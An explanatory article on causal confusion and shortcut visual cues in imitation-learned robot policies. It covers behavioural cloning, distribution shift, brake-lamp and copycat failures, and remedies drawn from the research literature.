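# Causal confusion and shortcut visual cues in imitation-learned robot policies

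## How robots learn by imitation and what a shortcut is

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. A person performs a task repeatedly, usually by steering the robot's arm remotely or moving it by hand, while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. A neural network then learns to produce similar movements from similar images. Nobody has to write a model of the task or a score for doing it well, which is much of the method's appeal for jobs like folding cloth or sorting parts, where both are hard to write.

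Recordings of demonstrations show what the demonstrator did but not why. A network trained on them can associate an action with something that merely happened to be in view, and the mistake goes unnoticed until that thing moves or disappears. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this problem, now known as causal confusion, with the example of a driving network that brakes only when the brake light on its own dashboard is lit.

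### Behavioural cloning

Most of the robot policies in this literature learn by behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as an ordinary supervised-learning problem: given this observation, predict that action. The idea is old (de Haan and colleagues trace it to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964). A policy is a function from observations to actions, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the average mismatch with the demonstrator as small as possible:

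$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t),\, a_t\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at recorded moment $t$, $a_t$ is the action the demonstrator took then, $N$ is the number of recorded moments and $\ell$ is the loss. For continuous actions such as joint velocities, $\ell$ is commonly the squared error. If the network predicts 0.25 radians per second and the demonstrator's joint moved at 0.30, this adds 0.0025 to the loss. For actions picked from a fixed list, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the demonstrator's choice. Either way, the loss depends only on how closely the network's output matches the demonstrator's action, not on whether the cup ended up under the coffee machine.

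A visuomotor policy acts from camera images, often combining a fixed camera's view of the table with a second view from the robot's wrist. Most policies also take in proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint angles and gripper pose. Some receive a history of earlier observations, and many receive a written instruction. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical arrangement, with joint angles and images as inputs and joint velocities as outputs. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, while the position and orientation of a cup can be described with six. The policy has to learn to extract those six from the image with only the demonstrated actions as a guide.

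Recent policies tend to output a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, instead of one action at a time. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk, takes new images and predicts the next one. Five policies come up repeatedly in the experiments:

- ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) predicts a chunk of upcoming joint positions from camera images and the robot's current joint positions, using a transformer, the network design behind language models.
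- Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and removes noise from them step by step until a usable action sequence remains. This helps where demonstrators disagree: if half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained on squared error alone tends towards the average, which runs into the obstacle.
- OpenVLA is an openly available vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and steered by a written instruction. It produces actions as a string of discrete tokens, much as a language model produces words.
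- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a VLA pretrained on large robot datasets. It generates continuous action chunks by flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction that carries random numbers towards a plausible action.
- π0.5 is its successor, aimed at homes and rooms that were absent from the training data.

Much of the pretraining data for such models has come from Open X-Embodiment, which contains more than a million recorded episodes from many laboratories and many kinds of robot. The laboratories collected their sub-datasets independently, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied a widely used selection of 27 sub-datasets and found that their images hardly overlap, so the camera viewpoint can indicate which task the robot will perform.

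Researchers often test these policies on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and SIMPLER. LIBERO simulates a Franka Panda arm and supplies demonstrations with camera images, written instructions and actions recorded as small changes to the gripper's pose. SIMPLER recreates the settings of two real-world datasets, Bridge and RT-1, so researchers can test a policy trained on real images without a physical robot. Simulation suits the study of shortcuts because an experimenter can move one object, or the camera, and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

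### Distribution shift

Supervised learning works when new data resemble the training data. For robots, this condition can fail in two ways, and engineers call both distribution shift. The obvious one is that the surroundings change. If someone repaints the wall or knocks the camera, the images no longer look like those in the recordings.

The less obvious one can occur even when the surroundings stay the same. During the demonstrations, the person's actions determined where the gripper went and therefore what the cameras saw, but in use the policy's actions determine this. Suppose the policy drifts a centimetre to the left of any path the demonstrator took. The next image shows the gripper somewhere it never was in training, so the policy's prediction from that image is likely to be a little worse, and the following image differs even more from the training images. De Haan and colleagues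 explain that the expert and the learned policy induce different distributions of states, so accuracy on the expert's states may not carry over to the states the policy encounters.

If each decision carried a 1% chance of taking the robot permanently outside familiar situations, a run of 300 decisions would stay within them only about 5% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because real policies often recover from small slips. Action chunks reduce drift by cutting the number of decisions. In DAgger, another remedy, the policy runs, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right actions, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. Because of drift, robot researchers trust closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions determine what it observes next, more than open-loop tests, in which the observations are recorded and errors don't affect them.

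A policy can drift without causal confusion, but distribution shift reveals the confusion where it exists. According to de Haan and colleagues, this is because a shift changes how the expert's actions relate to incidental features of the scene, but not how they relate to their real causes.

### A cup that always stands beside a bowl

Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup and place it under a coffee machine. In every demonstration, a bowl stands to the left of the cup, so the demonstrations fit going to the cup and going to the place beside the bowl equally well.

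The cup's position is a cause of the demonstrator's action, since the person reaches somewhere else if the cup moves. The bowl's position is only correlated with the action, because whoever laid out the counter put the two objects down together. If the bowl alone moved, the person would reach exactly as before. Moving only the bowl is an intervention, which means setting one variable from outside while leaving the rest unchanged. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot replace this intervention, since the two objects move together in all of them.

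A nuisance factor is a property of the observation that should not affect the correct action, such as wall colour or, here, the bowl's position. Whether something is a nuisance depends on the task. The bowl's position would matter if the bowl were in the arm's way, and an object's colour is irrelevant to "pick up the cup" but decisive for "pick up the red cup". Dai and colleagues point out that training a robot to ignore colour can make things worse for a user who cares about it.

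A shortcut is a cue that predicts the action in the training data but not once conditions change. Many nuisance factors never become shortcuts. If the wall colour varied at random across the demonstrations, for example, it would not help predict the action, so training would not favour using it. The bowl, however, predicts the action perfectly. Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy relies on such correlates instead of the causes of the action.

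Some simple algebra shows why the training loss is no help here. Measure positions in centimetres along the counter, with the cup at $c$ and the bowl always 20 cm to its left, at $b = c - 20$. Now consider a policy that aims the gripper at

$$w\,(b + 20) + (1 - w)\,c$$

where $w$ is the weight on the bowl. In every demonstration this expression equals $c$, whatever $w$ is. A policy that looks only at the cup ($w = 0$), one that looks only at the bowl ($w = 1$) and every mixture in between have the same training error, namely zero. Then somebody slides the bowl 10 cm further left, and the aim shifts by $10w$ centimetres. With $w = 1$ the gripper closes on air. With $w = 0.2$ it is off by 2 cm, which a wide gripper may forgive, so a policy can lean on a shortcut and still pass a test designed to expose it. Training settles on some value of $w$ for reasons unrelated to the task, such as which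 object is easier for the network to pick out. Xing and colleagues appeal to a known tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first, and a large bright bowl may well be a simpler pattern than a small white cup.

Xing and colleagues also give a general definition. They divide the factors behind an observation $x$ into those that causally influence the correct action $y$, written $u$, and all the others, written $v$. By assumption the correct action depends on $u$ alone, so $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid u)$. Shortcut learning is the case where the trained policy breaks this rule:

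$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \neq \pi_\theta(y \mid u)$$

A policy can learn a shortcut when $u$ and $v$ are not independent in the training data, that is, when $p_{\text{train}}(u, v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$. If $u$ is the cup's position and $v$ is the bowl's, the kitchen demonstrations are an extreme case, since either position determines the other. This second formula describes a dataset, whereas the first describes a policy, and a policy trained on correlated data may not use the shortcut. Finding out whether it does requires a second sort of intervention. Moving the bowl while the human does the task shows whether its position affects the human's actions, and moving it while the trained robot does the task shows whether it affects the robot's. The policy is confused where the two results differ, and most diagnostic work in this field attempts the robot's half of that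 comparison.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the robot, trained on the kitchen demonstrations, no longer picks up the cup after someone takes the bowl away. Three explanations fit this outcome. The policy may have been following the bowl. It may correctly depend on the cup but fail to locate it because the scene now looks unlike anything in training. Or it may locate the cup but lack the motor skill to grasp it from this angle, in which case the bowl had nothing to do with the failure.

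A success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes of failure, but the arm's movement often does. If the bowl is moved and the gripper travels to the usual spot beside it, the policy is using the wrong cue. Hesitant wandering suggests failed perception, and a gripper that reaches the cup but fumbles suggests missing skill. Moving the bowl is more informative than removing it because both objects are still present and familiar but now call for different actions, so the robot must follow one or the other. This is called a cue-conflict test. Dai and colleagues report that in their coffee task, policies trained with existing methods could come to focus on the bowl and then could not make coffee without it. The correlation in the data makes that explanation plausible, but the failure would look much the same if the empty patch of counter had disrupted the vision system.

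The ambiguity shows up in measurements as well. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with demonstrations that always paired each of two camera viewpoints with its own target object, then tested it with the pairings swapped. They recorded the success rate and a degree of shortcut learning, a human assessor's score for how far the robot did the task associated with the viewpoint instead of the instructed one. The policy scored 0.6 on the shortcut measure and succeeded at a rate of 0.2. After the researchers added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, the shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 0.75. The remaining quarter of attempts failed with no visible sign of the viewpoint shortcut. Those failures could have come from clumsy grasping, poor perception, or another shortcut that wasn't scored.

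In their simulated experiments on LIBERO, the two measures also diverged. As the training data became more varied, policies began to rely less on the viewpoint shortcut before they achieved any success. An evaluation that reported only success would have shown zero throughout that range and missed the change.

### What a high success rate leaves open

A robot's success is no easier to interpret than its failure. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that the model controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2 humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers with 96% success.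 This is an impressive proof of concept on working factory lines.

The 96% success rate is weak evidence of which cues the policy used. If the parts bins stay in the same places, as they tend to on a production line, a policy that recognises each bracket by its shape and one that reaches for the bin's usual position will both do well. There is some evidence against the crudest shortcuts. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, as saying that performance dropped only slightly on the move to the real line. A policy that relied heavily on the look of the place where it was developed should have suffered a larger drop, provided the two places looked different. The same article notes that the companies have not disclosed the number of trials, so the 96% could be 24 successes out of 25 or 2,400 out of 2,500. More trials would give a more precise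 success rate, but only for the current arrangement of the line. Swapping two of the bins would show whether the policy recognises the bracket or relies on its location.

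## Why low prediction error can hide the wrong cause

De Haan and colleagues illustrate causal confusion with two imagined driving networks that have the same architecture and train on the same demonstrations. One receives the full view from the driver's seat, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only the network with the covered dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a lamp that lights up when the driver brakes, and the network trained on the full view learns to brake when the lamp is on. The lamp is an effect of braking, but treating it as the cause adds very little to the training loss.

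### A rule that is 96% accurate and never brakes

Suppose a driver makes 20 stops of 10 frames each in a 1,000-frame recording, so 200 frames show braking. The brake lamp in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the lamp is on" is then wrong on the first frame of each stop, when the driver is braking but the lamp is still off, and on the first frame after each stop, when the driver has released the brake but the lamp is still on. That makes 40 errors in 1,000 frames, or 96% accuracy.

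If the rule controls the car, the car never starts to brake. The car is moving and the lamp is dark, so the rule doesn't brake, which keeps the lamp dark in the next frame too. On the recording, the rule matched the driver in 180 of the 200 braking frames, but in all 180 the driver had already begun the stop. The 20 braking frames it got wrong are the ones in which the driver decided to stop.

Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't catch this, because the lamp behaves the same way in them. A policy that watches the road but misreads a random 5% of frames would drive jerkily, but it would stop for pedestrians. Its accuracy is 95%, while the lamp rule's is 96% (40 errors in 1,000 frames), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the lamp rule. Doubling the camera's frame rate would raise the lamp rule's accuracy to 98% without improving its driving, because the same drive would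 yield 2,000 frames and still only 40 errors.

### The past as a common cause

De Haan and colleagues explain the lamp's predictive power with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Write $X^t = [X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t]$ for the observation at time $t$, split into separate factors such as the pedestrian's position and the state of the lamp, and $A^t$ for the driver's action. Some factors cause the action and the rest are nuisance variables. All of them depend on the previous state and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, which makes $Z^t$ a confounder, meaning a common cause that produces a correlation between its effects. In the car:

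$$\text{lamp}^t \;\leftarrow\; Z^t \;\rightarrow\; \text{pedestrian}^t \;\rightarrow\; A^t$$

Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian in the road, and the braking turns on the brake lamp. A moment later the pedestrian is still there, so the driver is still braking. The lit lamp and the current braking are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other.

An intervention would show that the lamp does not cause the braking. In the recording, the lamp is lit in 200 frames and the driver brakes in 180 of them, so $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{lamp on})$ is 0.9. If a mechanic switched the lamp on in randomly chosen frames, the driver would ignore it and brake as often as usual, so $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{lamp on}))$ is 0.2. A cloned policy that used only the lamp would learn the 0.9. But once the policy drives, its own actions determine $Z^t$, and the correlation created by the human's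 driving no longer holds. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a model that predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must contain the correct causal graph.

Extra information can make an imitation-learned policy perform worse. In ordinary supervised learning, an additional input is at worst useless, given enough data, because the test data contain the same correlations as the training data. In imitation learning, an additional input may predict the expert's actions very well during training but stop working when the policy takes over. De Haan and colleagues treat worse performance after a distribution shift, despite more information, as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

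Statistical analysis of the demonstrations can fail to identify the true causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues showed this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. They gave the policy the expert's previous action as an extra input and measured mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with the expert's action, and the nuisance input shared 0.654. A standard causal-discovery test checks whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. Under that condition, the real causes fell to 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the nuisance input to 0.027, which would suggest that nothing in the observation causes the action. The test fails because the simulator computes the car's present state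 exactly from its previous state and action, so observing the present state adds no information once those are known.

### Better predictions, lower reward

The 2019 experiments used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, a one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observation, as one more number in the input for MountainCar and Hopper and as a small white digit in the corner of the screen for the Atari games. The comparison policies received random noise in place of the number in the first two tasks and the original images in the games. The policies otherwise had the same architectures and demonstrations, and all of them reached near-zero error on held-out expert data.

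Policies that received the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy whose input showed the previous action as a digit had a lower validation loss than the policy without the digit, but it got less reward. Earlier work had shown the same pattern in driving policies that receive a history of observations.

The researchers planted these cues, so the results don't show how often such cues occur naturally. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) reports a naturally occurring one, the score displayed on the screen in unmodified Pong. A policy trained on the ordinary images played poorly whether the score was visible or covered, while a policy trained with the score covered played well in both conditions. Because the first policy played poorly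 even on ordinary images, its failure can't be explained merely by the covered screen looking unfamiliar.

Low error can also mislead on a present-day robot arm. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained ACT, Diffusion Policy, π0.5 and SmolVLA to pick up a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success rates over 930 attempts on the real arm. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. The arm never left its rest pose in 96% of that version's attempts. The held-out demonstrations could not include this failure because the demonstrator always moved.

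The recordings began with an idle period before the demonstrator moved. When Cowling cut that period from the training data, matched models went from 2 successes in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. This is consistent with a policy that had learned that an arm at rest stays at rest, like the dark lamp that stays dark in the car example, though Cowling did not test which input provided the cue. The ranking by error is also partly an artefact, because Cowling scored Diffusion Policy over 24 future steps and ACT over 100, and errors grow as models predict further ahead. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared more fairly because both were scored over 50 steps. With 200 training demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Almost all of that gap came from attempts in which SmolVLA's arm never started moving.

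### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues address causal confusion by learning a policy for every possible set of causes and then using new evidence to choose among them. Each of the $n$ factors either is or isn't a cause, so there are $2^n$ possible sets. That is 8 for the three inputs of MountainCar and more than a billion for the 30 factors they used in Pong, which is too many to train a separate network for each.

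They train one network instead. Each training step draws a random mask $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones, and multiplies the observation by it, so that factors with a zero disappear:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{G}\Big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]),\, A\big)\Big]$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication factor by factor. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish a hidden factor from one whose value is zero. After training, each mask defines a policy. For instance, the mask that hides only the lamp gives a policy that predicts the driver's actions from all the other factors.

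The search for the right mask can use episode returns, meaning the total reward from one run:

1. Give every factor a weight of zero, which makes all masks equally likely.
2. Draw a mask with probability proportional to $\exp\langle w, G\rangle$, where $\langle w, G\rangle$ is the sum of the weights of the factors it leaves visible.
3. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record the return.
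4. Refit the weights by linear regression on all the masks and returns so far, then draw again.

At the end, the method keeps the factors with positive weights. In the car example, episodes with the lamp visible would tend to end badly, so the lamp's weight would turn negative and the search would drop it. Fitting one weight per factor makes the search feasible because the method doesn't have to score every mask. However, a sum of separate weights cannot represent two factors that help only in combination.

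When no reward is available, the search can run a mixture of the masked policies, find the states where they disagree most, and query the expert for the action to take in those states. In the car example, the policies would disagree when a pedestrian is ahead and the lamp is off. A single answer from the driver would then count against every mask that relies on the lamp.

On MountainCar and Hopper, both versions of the search, one using episode returns and the other expert queries, identified the true causes. After tens of episodes, the return-based version produced policies that earned nearly as much reward as policies that had never seen the nuisance input. The query-based version closed only part of the gap, but it needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The return-based search also improved the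 policies in all three Atari games and closed the gap completely in Pong and UpNDown. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to agreement with the expert being an imperfect proxy for reward.

The mask-trained network depends on the search. Park and colleagues tested it without the search on 27 Atari games with the previous action displayed. It averaged 71.7% on a scale where 100% is human performance, against 73.2% for plain behavioural cloning. Needing the search is a serious limitation for a real robot, because returns require a reward measure, which imitation learning was supposed to make unnecessary, and somebody has to let the bad policies run. Park and colleagues' own alternative, which randomly hides whole objects during training, needs no search.

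The method also assumes disentangled inputs, in which each number describes a separate property of the scene. Camera images don't come in that form, so for the games de Haan and colleagues used a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them, with a penalty that encourages the numbers to vary independently. To test how much the assumption matters, they applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs. This loses no information, but each new input is a blend of the old ones, so no mask can remove the previous action without also removing part of the car's real state. The reward was −137 with the original inputs and −145 with the rotated ones after 30 episodes of search, and −140 and −165 after 20 expert queries. MountainCar deducts one point per time step, so the car took 8 and 25 more steps with the rotated inputs.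 De Haan and colleagues give no error bars for these comparisons, and the smaller difference may be due to chance.

### Randomising the starting state

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid both rewards and expert queries by using the starting point of each demonstration, which experimenters usually control anyway. Later observations share a past that can correlate them, whereas the first observation follows no earlier actions and reflects only the uncontrolled circumstances of the set-up. If the experimenter draws the starting state at random, those circumstances can no longer link the state to a nuisance factor.

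For each factor of the first observation, the algorithm uses all the demonstrations to look for a variable of the starting state that is statistically related to both that factor and the expert's actions over the next few steps. If it finds none, it masks the factor. Ordinary behavioral cloning then trains the policy on the factors that remain.

The cup and bowl from the kitchen demonstrations show why the random start matters. If the experimenter places them independently, the cup's position is related to the person's movements, and the bowl's position is related to where the bowl appears in the image. No variable is related to both the movements and where the bowl appears, so the algorithm masks the bowl. If the bowl had always stood beside the cup, the cup's position would have been related to both, and the algorithm would have kept the bowl.

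Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm almost surely never masks a factor that the expert uses. Any remaining mistakes are nuisance factors that it fails to mask. The proof assumes, among other things, that the causal structure stays the same over time and that the expert attends only to information that reflects the underlying state.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems with the previous action drawn into the image. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a square changed colour with the last action. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the position of a red dot encoded the last two motor commands. Masking clearly beat plain cloning on both. On CartPole it did almost as well as a policy for which they had covered the square by hand. On Reacher a gap remained, probably because the β-VAE had not fully separated the dot from the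 rest of the scene, which would be harder still in a cluttered kitchen.

### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the fault in these experiments isn't causal, because the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is fully observed. When nothing relevant is hidden and unlimited data cover every situation, cloning recovers the expert's behaviour. On their account, a policy that relies on the previous action has had too little data, or belongs to a class of models too limited to represent the expert's rule, and feedback then turns its small error into a large one.

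The 1,000-frame recording partly supports them. In 20 frames, the driver is braking for a pedestrian ahead but the lamp is off. In another 20, the road is clear and the driver isn't braking, but the lamp is on. If the pedestrian is visible, predicting from the road gets all 1,000 frames right, while predicting from the lamp gets 960 right. A sufficiently capable and well-trained network should therefore learn to use the road.

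Spencer and colleagues' analysis depends on the ratio $C$ of how often the policy meets a situation to how often the expert did. Suppose the road presents the same hazards whatever the car does. The human driver met a hazard with a dark lamp in 20 frames, whereas the lamp rule, which never lights the lamp, meets it in 200, so $C$ is 10. With an error rate $\epsilon$ of 0.04 over $T = 1{,}000$ frames, their bound on the number of errors in use is $TC\epsilon = 400$. The lamp rule makes 200 errors in use, compared with 40 on the recording.

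Their remedy is to run the policy in a simulator and reweight the demonstrations by these ratios. The 20 onset frames then count tenfold, which raises the lamp rule's error to 20%, while the policy that misreads 5% of frames at random stays at 5%. The right policy now has the lower error, and the method requires no causal graph or further questions to the expert. Reweighting fails when the policy reaches situations that the expert never visited, because the demonstrations contain no frames from them. This happens with the bowl that always stood beside the cup, since no recorded frame shows the two objects apart.

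If an extra input does harm because data and training are limited, better training should remove that harm. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments of this kind with stronger optimisation and different model classes. With 25 expert trajectories, they found no harm from adding the previous action on MountainCar, where average reward was −107.8 without it and −105.4 with it. With the previous action added, average reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and from 3,353 to 2,919 on the four-legged Ant. Results varied so much between runs that these drops are only suggestive, but better training may not have removed all the harm.

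Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden information changes the argument. If the driver brakes for a siren that the camera cannot record, even unlimited data will not make cloning safe. Kaddour and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, describe the 2019 setting as one where the inputs are fully observed and only the expert's use of them is unknown. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead treats the road hazard as a hidden confounder that both makes the expert brake and lights the lamp. The description that fits a given robot depends on what its cameras can record.

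*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes hidden confounders from both the 2019 problem and accumulated error, using an example from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega and colleagues, 2021). An expert knows which of five slot-machine arms is the good one and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The good arm pays out three times in four and the others one time in four. A cloned policy doesn't know which arm is good, so its first pull is random. If that pull pays nothing, the probability that the arm is the good one should fall from 20% to about 8%. But the clone learned from recordings in which a pull was evidence of the expert's knowledge, and it treats its own random pull as the same kind of evidence. Its estimate rises to 33%, so it tends to pull the same arm again. In *Sequence Model Imitation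 Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) simulated 2,000 pulls of a similar machine. In some settings the clone repeated its first choice throughout, whereas learners trained on their own interactions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

Removing the misleading input tests whether causal confusion is the only problem. If it is, the policy should recover. If errors also accumulate through ordinary drift, performance should still decline on longer tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, built simulated mazes in which a hidden wind pushes a four-legged robot and disturbs its compass, and then changed the wind after training. Cloning with the compass reading never reached the goal. Without it, cloning succeeded in 77.9% of runs in a medium maze and 39.8% in a large one, compared with 87.6%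 and 55.9% for the expert. The clone's share of expert performance therefore fell from 89% to 71% as successful runs lengthened from about 300 steps to 700. In a maze for a humanoid robot, with runs of over 1,000 steps and a misleading vibration sensor, cloning succeeded in 5.4% of runs with the sensor and 10.4% without it, compared with 33.8% for the expert. A humanoid is also harder to control, so run length may not explain that whole decline. The policies had both problems, and removing the misleading input fixed only the causal confusion.

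Whether training on the policy's own runs helps depends on what breaks the correlation. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets a policy act and rewards it for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's. On Hopper, de Haan and colleagues found that GAIL learned about equally well with and without the previous action as an input, which favours the distribution-shift account. The policy's own actions broke the correlation during training, so GAIL could adapt to it. In Tagor and colleagues' medium maze, the correlation broke only when the wind changed after training. GAIL then reached the goal in 74.1% of runs without the compass and in none with it. Under the training wind, GAIL had earned similar returns with and without the compass, so even a closed-loop test under those conditions would have missed the problem.

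## Copying past actions from observation history

A single camera image often lacks information the robot needs. It can show the car ahead but not whether that car is slowing down, or a cup of coffee but not how much sugar is already in it. Several recent frames can provide this information, but Wen, Lin and colleagues point out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) that several earlier projects that tried this got their best results with one frame. The extra frames improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered the policy's reward.

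Consecutive frames reveal the demonstrator's last action. If the gripper is at 30 cm in one frame and at 31 cm a tenth of a second later, it was moving at 10 cm/s, and the last command must have been close to that. A network can learn this subtraction without anyone labelling the past action.

The last action is also a good predictor of the next one, because people move smoothly. If a demonstrator speeds the gripper up evenly from rest to 20 cm/s over one second, at ten frames per second, repeating the last action is off by only 2 cm/s at each frame. A policy that estimates the right speed from the distance to the cup, and is typically off by 3 cm/s, has a higher loss. On the robot, however, the repeating policy starts at rest, so it keeps commanding zero speed and the gripper doesn't move.

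Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs. It is a form of causal confusion in which the previous action is the misleading cue, like the brake lamp.

### A stopped car that stays stopped

A driving policy can copy past actions from a single frame if it also receives the car's speed, which largely reflects recent throttle and braking. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained networks to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator, from one image and the car's measured speed. In the training data, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped a moment later, so zero speed predicts no throttle. The trained cars stopped too often and had trouble starting again,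 which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

A run counted as an inertia failure if the car applied no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data, and in most scenarios 10 hours of demonstrations gave better results than 50 or 100. This is some evidence against the argument of Spencer and colleagues that harm from extra inputs comes from limited data, but it doesn't refute it, because more hours of ordinary driving mostly add more of the same situations.

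As a remedy, the researchers added a second output that predicts the car's speed from the image. The image network then has to pick up visual signs of speed, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, and the policy depends less on the speed reading. Some cars still failed to restart, but in an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

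### Better predictions, worse driving

*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) directly compared driving with and without history in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The driving network received a dashboard-camera image and an overhead drawing of nearby cars and pedestrians, which other networks had inferred from the same image. In some versions, the drawing also showed the car's own recent positions. The game's navigation system served as the expert and supplied 2.5 million frames. The researchers tested each version ten times in each of eight new locations.

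| Overhead drawing | Past positions | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

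Perplexity here means the cross-entropy loss on held-out demonstrations, so lower is better and values below 1 are possible. The distances have no stated unit. Collision rates varied widely, but for both kinds of drawing, the network predicted the expert better and drove worse when it was given past positions. Adding a road map instead did not improve prediction, and it shortened the distance by 19% and 9%, compared with 46% and 59% for past positions. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse driving to overfitting to the expert's data, while de Haan and colleagues, who reproduce the first two rows, take the results as strong evidence of causal confusion. The figures fit both explanations, because nobody tested what the network did with the past positions.

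*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) reports such a test on a simulated drone that flies through forests. The policy generates velocity commands by flow matching, and its inputs include the camera image, the goal and its own last command. Its median error on held-out expert frames was 0.02 m/s, yet it completed none of 60 missions. Lee then took recorded frames and replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the last command changed the output by a median of 0.85 m/s, whereas replacing the image or goal changed it by 0.01 m/s.

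When the network was given mismatched inputs, its output moved to within 0.31 m/s of the expert's command in the other frame, although commands in two frames typically differ by 1.13 m/s. This shift toward a specific command is evidence of copying rather than general confusion caused by unfamiliar inputs.

Another approach is to keep the history and change the destination. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) did this with a driving planner in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. The planner completed 51% of recorded trips but only 31% of the trips with altered goals, even when it always followed the predicted path that ended nearest the goal. Some of the new goals may have been harder to reach.

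### Measuring how far a policy repeats itself

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in the policies' behaviour. They used six simulated robots, hid the velocities and trained policies on the joint positions from two consecutive moments. They then trained a small separate network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the policy's. The comparison gives the action predictability ratio:

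$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{expert}}}{\epsilon_{\text{policy}}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error of the small network. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's are from theirs. Wen and colleagues plot the logarithm of this ratio, while later work uses the ratio itself. On the one-legged Hopper, the errors were 0.0086 for the expert and 0.00107 for the policy, a ratio of 8. The ratio exceeded 1 on all six robots, and robots with higher ratios tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Some HalfCheetah policies never started to move.

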